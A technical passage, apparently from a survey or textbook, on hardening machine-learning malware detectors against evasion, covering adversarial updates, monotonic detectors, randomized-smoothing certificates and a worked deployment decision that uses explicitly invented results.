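Developers have to update a detector as malware changes, and this can undo earlier hardening. McFadden and colleagues tested this over three years on their seven Android detectors. The ordinary update added 400 newly labelled apps each month, chosen because the detector was least certain about them. A second kind, which they call robust active learning, also added the evasive versions that one round of REPLICANT produced from the newly collected malware.

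The table gives averages over the seven detectors. The F1 score covers unaltered apps across the whole period.

| Training and updates | F1 score | ASR, white-box policy | ASR, black-box policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| No hardening, ordinary updates | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, ordinary updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
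| Hardened, updates with evasive examples | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates restored most of the detectors' ability to recognise new malware, but let the white-box attack's success rate rise from 0.1% to 19.4%. Presumably, nothing in the new apps reinforced what the detectors had learned from the evasive examples. Adding new evasive examples to the updates kept the rate at 0.6%, and the F1 score was less than one point below that of ordinary updates without hardening.

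However, these attackers were policies from the detectors' original training period that didn't relearn after the hardening or any update. The 0.6% therefore shows that an old attack still fails. A new attack could do much better, as newly trained policies did in the test without monthly updates.

The 19.4% recovery is more worrying for the same reason. The attacker learned nothing new and regained about a fifth of the lost success only because the developer had updated the detector.

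A developer can check for this by rerunning the attack after every update, with a newly trained policy and any new harmless code that an attacker could transplant. The F1 score won't reveal the problem, because it stays high while the detector loses the robustness it gained from adversarial training.

### Guarantees from the detector's design

All the methods so far rely on examples, which may miss the attack that matters. The monotonic detector that Gimenez and colleagues propose relies instead on features that the attacker can only raise. If it flags program *P* at threshold τ, then for every altered version *P*′:

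$$f(\varphi(P'))\ge f(\varphi(P))\ge \tau$$

The detector therefore flags *P*′ as well. This holds for any number of permitted changes, in any order or combination, and for any amount of added material. It also holds against an attacker who knows everything about the detector, because no evasive version exists.

Several things fall outside the guarantee:

- It doesn't cover malware that the detector misses before alteration.
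- It doesn't cover a change that lowers even one feature. Gimenez and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the source code, because someone who has it can remove imported functions, for example.
- It depends on the developer's list of what attackers can do. One of the 40 hand-picked features records a missing digital signature, so an attacker who manages to sign the file could presumably lower it.

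Decision trees lost less of their ordinary detection ability than neural networks did, but the loss was still large. With the 40 features, an ordinary tree-based detector scored 92.3% at separating malware from harmless files, and a monotonic version scored 76.2%. These scores average over all thresholds, so a defender still needs to measure the TPR on unmodified malware at the intended FPR.

A monotonic model has no robustness guarantee if an attacker can lower the values of its features. An attacker can lower many of the EMBER features, and the monotonic network using them withstood attacks on 71.5% of programs, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network.

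ERDALT, the same researchers' system for learning safe combinations of features, has a narrower guarantee. Let δ be the change that one transformation makes to the features, and let *L* be the weighted sums that the detector computes first. Training tries to make *L*(δ) zero or positive for every δ in the attack examples. If an attacker then applies *n* transformations with known effects, the effects add up:

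$$L(\varphi(P'))-L(\varphi(P))=\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\delta_i)\ge 0$$

The sums can't fall, and the rest of the detector is monotonic, so the score can't fall either. This guarantee covers every combination of the known effects, including ones absent from the examples. It doesn't cover effects missing from the examples, and it requires the list of possible effects to be finite.

About eight of the 200 test programs still evaded ERDALT, either because the examples didn't cover some effects or because training hadn't fully enforced the condition. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, not certified.

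They also tried dropping every feature that an example attack had lowered. A monotonic tree-based detector using the remaining features withstood every attack and scored 86.7% on ordinary detection. Adversarial training with the same 1,033 examples scored 97.6% and withstood about 95% of attacks. Each attack had only 60 seconds per program, so an attacker with more time might have widened the gap in robustness.

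### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a single verdict with a vote. In its standard form, developed for images, the detector classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added to every feature, and returns the most common verdict. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gets that verdict, and *p* is above one half, then no change smaller than this radius can alter it:

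$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The radius is a straight-line distance between lists of features. It grows with more noise or a more one-sided vote.

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) adapt this to Windows programs. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50. To make a noisy copy of a file, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add noise to 10% of the features in the rest. They train the detector on noisy copies of malware, and it then classifies each new file by a vote over 50 noisy copies.

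To allow for the limited number of votes, they replace *p* with a cautious lower estimate. In their example, 90 votes out of 100 give an estimate of 0.78, and with σ = 0.3 the radius is about 0.23. The claimed guarantee covers every change to the feature list whose length is less than this radius.

Few useful changes to a program may be small enough to stay within the certified radius. At the same noise level, even a unanimous vote of 50 gives a radius of only about 0.3. If one feature is a plain count of sections, adding one section moves the file by 1, which is outside that radius. The certificate doesn't identify any kind of program change that stays within the radius.

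A more serious problem is that the formula assumes noise on every feature, whereas this method leaves most features unchanged in each copy. Consider a detector that flags a file when one feature is at least 1, and a malicious file where that feature is 1.01. The method leaves the feature unchanged in 72% of copies, sets it to zero in 20% and adds noise in 8%. About 76% of copies are flagged, so the formula certifies the verdict within a radius of about 0.21. But lowering the feature by only 0.02 makes about 96% of copies look harmless, which reverses the verdict. The stated certificate therefore can't be correct for this kind of noise, which needs a different proof.

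The tests also provide little evidence of robustness. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a tool that changes instructions but preserves behaviour. This gave the detectors almost nothing to defend against, since the ordinary one still caught 99.80% of the altered files and the smoothed one 99.86%. The smoothed detector did much better when they also disturbed 40% of the feature groups at random (99.60% compared with 84.14%). But this noise resembles the noise it was trained on, and no attacker searched for changes that would make the vote label malware as benign.

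Both detectors had a clean accuracy of about 99.8%, but the smoothed one has to classify 50 copies of every file. A defender should look for small radii and for verdicts that change when an attacker targets the vote directly.

Giri and colleagues also list byte-level smoothing methods from 2023 that certify robustness to appended bytes or to changes in one contiguous stretch of a file. These limits on what an attacker can change are easier to compare with a real attack, but they would not cover changes spread across the file.

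### A worked decision

Suppose a company uses MalConv to check Windows files, then uses a slower sandbox to run every file that passes. It wants to skip the second check. It is concerned about two known attack families, appended bytes and relocated code, and has 30 days of processor time available. The FPR has to stay at 0.1%. Before training, the company decides that no attack may succeed more than 30% of the time and that clean TPR may fall by at most two percentage points.

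Training on both families with real attacks would take too much computation, since training on relocated code alone took Lucas and colleagues about 117 days of processor time. Monotonic detectors miss too much ordinary malware, and the smoothing certificate doesn't cover either family. GreedyBlock fits the compute budget and has the best evidence for this kind of detector, so the company trains two GreedyBlock detectors with different block budgets. Each takes 11 days, for a total of 22.

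The company chooses between the detectors by attacking them with appended bytes, because that attack runs quickly. Testing 300 malicious programs at three limits on file growth takes about 75 minutes per detector. The company keeps relocated code out of both training and selection. It then tests the original MalConv and the chosen detector by applying relocated code to 300 different malicious programs, at the 5% limit only, which takes about 1.7 days per detector. Each detector has its own threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, set on harmless files kept out of training. The company then checks for false alarms on another set of harmless files, and should expect about 50 in 50,000 files.

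These are invented results:

| Test | Original MalConv | Chosen detector |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on new harmless files | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Clean TPR | 96% | 95% |
| ASR, appended bytes, rerun | 95% | 18% |
| ASR, relocated code, files made for the original | 99% | 12% |
| ASR, relocated code, rerun | 99% | 55% |

The detector should not be deployed. The results on the replayed files suggest that it has learned to handle relocated code, but an attacker who reruns the attack still gets 55% of the detected malware through. The limit is 30%, and with 300 programs, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

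The chosen detector would still catch about 43% of malware under the rerun attack, compared with about 1% for the original. The company can reasonably use the chosen detector in front of the sealed environment, but it shouldn't remove that second check.

If the company gets more processor time, it could add relocated code to the training. It could start with the single-pass version of the attack, which already helped a lot in the 2023 experiments. Relocated code would then no longer test generalization, so the company would need to hold out another family of changes, such as equivalent instructions or header edits, and test on malware it hasn't already used to make decisions.

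Even if relocated code had passed, the company would still have needed to test both changes in the same program before skipping the second check. It should also try a family that doesn't insert blocks of bytes, because both known families do, and GreedyBlock was designed with those two in mind.
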